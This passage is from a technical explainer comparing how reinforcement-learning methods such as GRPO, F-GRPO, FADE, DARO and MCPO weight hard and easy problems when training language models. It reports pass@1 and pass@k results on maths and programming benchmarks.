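| None | 10.9% | 70.5% | 9.3% | 70.7% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% | 17.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% | 16.4% | 57.9% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 17.7% | 61.7% |
| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% | 19.2% | 63.3% |

In maths, F-GRPO scored 6.2 points higher on pass@256 and 1.3 points higher on pass@1 than GRPO with the same group size. It matched the pass@256 of GRPO with groups of 32 while generating a quarter as many answers. Plyusov and colleagues tested the extra factor on three models with three training algorithms each. It raised average maths pass@256 in all nine cases and never lowered average maths pass@1.

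These results show that emphasising harder problems need not reduce single-attempt accuracy, but two rows in the table limit how much can be attributed to F-GRPO. The untrained model already had a pass@256 of 70.5% in maths, so F-GRPO prevented a loss rather than increasing the number of problems the model could eventually solve. F-GRPO's factor can only reduce advantages, so it also makes the updates smaller overall. Lowering the learning rate by a matching amount produced 5.1 of the 6.2 points in maths but only 2.0 of the 7.4 points on the other tasks, so the choice of problems seems to have mattered more there.

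GRPO can lower pass@k by making a model less likely to solve some problems at all, as well as through the loss of alternative solutions discussed in the previous section. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model to solve mazes, counting only one sequence of moves as correct in each. Depending on the group size, GRPO reached a pass@256 of 67.3% to 76.9%, and F-GRPO reached 75.9% to 96.5%. F-GRPO improved pass@1 at every group size as well. Because each maze had only one correct answer, a loss of pass@k couldn't come from losing alternative solutions.

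In *Harder Is Better*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a similar improvement in single-attempt accuracy. They first replace GRPO's standard deviation with the average absolute difference from the mean reward, which gives every problem with mixed results the same total push. They then multiply each problem's push by a factor proportional to e^(−p/T), where a smaller T favours hard problems more strongly. With T = 1, for example, a problem with one success in eight would get about 2.1 times the push of one with seven in eight.

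Their method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks from 37.6% to 39.8%. Accuracy also rose on the comparatively easy MATH500, from 72.2% to 74.3%. Dai and colleagues suggest that learning harder problems also helps with easier ones, because the harder problems often combine or restate them. In Barakat and colleagues' terms, such problems would have positive agreement scores.

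### How far to shift the focus

Decugis and colleagues tested a range of weights that differ only in how strongly they favour hard problems. Each multiplies the Dr. GRPO advantage by (1 − p)^(α−1), so a problem's total push is

p(1 − p)^α,

which is largest at p = 1/(1 + α). They call this the focus. Dr. GRPO has α = 1 and a focus of 50%, while α = 2 moves the focus to 33%.

Putting more weight on hard problems during training changes how much the model gains from extra attempts. On the software benchmark, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts fell roughly in proportion to k^(−b). The exponent b was 0.39 before training and 0.34 after training with Dr. GRPO, so doubling the number of attempts eliminated about 24% of the remaining failures before training and 21% after it. Dr. GRPO mainly turned problems the model sometimes solved into problems it usually solved. The exponent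 stayed at 0.39 with α = 2 and fell only to 0.37 with MaxRL.

Decugis and colleagues compared fixed weights for a 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Weights with a focus between 25% and 40% gave the best pass@100. F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 has a focus in this range, while the focus of pass@8 is well below it.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
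|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 42.3% | 52.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4% | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Pass@8 | 33.8% | 51.7% | 61.1% |
| Fixed focus at 33% | 40.3% | 56.6% | 66.0% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 58.0% | 68.2% |

Training for pass@8 did worse than Dr. GRPO even at pass@100. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight, because the pass@8 method also stops penalising wrong answers and reinforces a correct answer only when the other seven attempts fail. By contrast, the fixed focus at 33% improved all three measures.

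The same fixed focus greatly reduced single-attempt accuracy in another test. Decugis and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems and then tested it on AIME, the maths competition. On the 2024 AIME problems, its pass@1 was only 41.2%, compared with 58.4% for Dr. GRPO. On the 2025 problems, its pass@1 was also lower (27.4% against 46.1%), but its pass@100 was higher (84.6% against 80.0%). Testing only on programming problems, the kind used in training, would have missed the drop in pass@1, because the model scored 61.2% on LiveCodeBench, close to Dr. GRPO's 62.0%.

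### A focus that moves

FADE, or Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy, is Decugis and colleagues' attempt to avoid choosing a fixed focus. It sets

α = (1 − average solve rate)/average solve rate,

using a moving average over recent training batches. This always puts the focus at the current average solve rate. When the model solves a quarter of its attempts, α is 3, and a problem with a solve rate of 10% gets 81 times the weight of one at 90%. When the model solves half, α is 1 and all problems have equal weight. When it solves three quarters, α is 1/3, and the problem at 90% now gets 4.3 times the weight of the one at 10%. The bonus for hard problems has by then become a bonus for easy ones.

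Decugis and colleagues argue that the hard problems remaining late in training are often faulty or too hard for the model, so with a fixed focus on them, noise would make up more and more of each update. FADE also increases the penalty for wrong answers when the model's choice of words becomes too predictable, to keep the model from settling on a few solutions too early.

FADE had the best results at every number of attempts in the table above, and it also led on the same benchmark with the 32-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 AIME problems, it raised that model's pass@1 to 64.6%, but a fixed scheme that adds weight to successes on hard problems and to failures on easy ones reached 70.3%. FADE's improvement over Dr. GRPO therefore doesn't show that the weight has to adapt.

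Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, recommend moving the focus in the opposite direction. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with fixed weights that favoured either easy or hard problems. Favouring easy problems led to the fastest learning at first, but favouring hard ones worked better later. At the end of training, favouring hard problems gave the best results on AIME 2025, while favouring easy ones gave slightly better pass@1 on MATH and AMC23, another competition.

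Their own method mixes the two bonuses. If s is the current average solve rate, a problem's total push is proportional to

s√(1 − p) + (1 − s)√p.

When the model solves a quarter of its attempts, this weight is largest for problems with a solve rate of 90%, whereas FADE would focus on those at 25%. When the model solves three quarters, the two methods focus on problems with solve rates of 10% and 75%, respectively. Yu and colleagues' method raised GRPO's pass@1 on MATH from 76.5% to 78.3% and its pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 46.7% to 56.7%. The moving focus accounts for only part of these gains, because the method also reduces the reinforcement of correct answers early in training.

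The models' different starting points may explain the disagreement. Yu and colleagues argue that easy problems help early in training because the model learns the answer format and basic patterns of reasoning from them. Decugis and colleagues' programming models had already learned from worked solutions before reinforcement learning, so they probably needed less of this practice. Neither group tested the other's schedule, and both report gains over standard methods, so the evidence doesn't yet support a general rule about which problems should come first.

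A third approach learns the schedule during training. *DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) groups problems by their number of correct rollouts and gives each group an adjustable weight w. Training minimises w × loss − log w for each group, which is lowest when w = 1/loss. A group with twice the loss therefore gets half the weight, so no level of difficulty dominates. Group DRO does the reverse, giving high-loss groups more weight, but the loss in DARO reflects the size of the training signal rather than how badly the model is doing.

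DARO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths benchmarks from 49.4% with GRPO to 50.8%. When Plyusov and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, it matched GRPO's maths pass@1 of 37.3% and raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.4%.

### Forgetting problems the model has mastered

Giving harder problems more weight weakens the training signal that keeps the model solving easy ones. Under GRPO and its variants, a problem provides no signal when every rollout on it is correct, because all the advantages are then zero. Updates from other problems can still change the model's answers to it, and the reward doesn't correct those changes until some rollouts fail.

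In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the resulting loss. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 16 rollouts per problem and called a problem mastered if all 16 were correct. Late in training, about a quarter of the problems in a batch met this standard. When they retested the model on these problems after the next training step, its average accuracy had fallen to about 95%.

Some of that fall would have happened even if the model had forgotten nothing. A model with a true solve rate of 95% on a problem gets all 16 attempts right 44% of the time, and its expected accuracy on the next attempts is still 95%. The problems with perfect scores therefore include some on which the model was lucky. Testing the same model twice, with no training in between, would have shown the size of this effect.

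Results from preventing changes on mastered problems are better evidence. Liao and colleagues added a penalty that applies only to these problems, and only when the probability of a token in an answer changes by more than about 1% in one update. They also stopped the total push from shrinking as a problem's solve rate rises above 50%. At a solve rate of 15/16, the push is roughly twice as large as in GRPO, so problems that the model has nearly mastered get a bonus.

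| Training | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (DAPO) | 40.0% | 64.8% |
| Extra push only | 40.4% | 65.6% |
| Penalty only | 44.2% | 68.1% |
| Both | 44.6% | 70.1% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came from the penalty. The test had only 30 problems, with eight attempts at each, so the full 4.6-point gain amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 240. But pass@1 also rose on two other competitions and with a 14-billion-parameter model, and pass@8 rose in most cases. Protecting what the model already knew did not seem to stop it from learning to solve harder problems.

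This suggests that a designer could keep a bonus for hard problems and lose less single-attempt accuracy by separately limiting how much the model changes on problems it already solves. Liao and colleagues didn't test their penalty with such a bonus, so its effect there is unknown.

### Problems the model never solves

The pass@k weight reaches its maximum of k when the solve rate is zero, but no weight has any effect there, because there is no success to reinforce and the gradient is zero. Penalising all the wrong answers would produce an update, but it wouldn't identify the right answer.

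Many groups give no signal even when the solve rate is above zero. Using Big-Math's solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be all correct or all wrong, as would 17% of groups of 64. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems. Some of these are probably solvable, because a model with a solve rate of 1% has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. More rollouts would help with those problems, but not with any that the model cannot solve.

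A large weight is also risky when successes are very rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers. About 10 of every 11 accepted answers are then wrong. The measured solve rate is only about 1.1%, so a bonus for hard problems would give these mostly wrong answers a large weight.

A model can begin to solve a problem for which it has no correct rollouts by training on other problems, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. This may be why Liao and colleagues' method reduced the share of problems with no correct rollouts, even though both of its changes act on problems that the model mostly or always solves. But this transfer has limits. In Decugis and colleagues' software training with Dr. GRPO, the share of groups with no success stopped falling after about 200 steps, at 24%.
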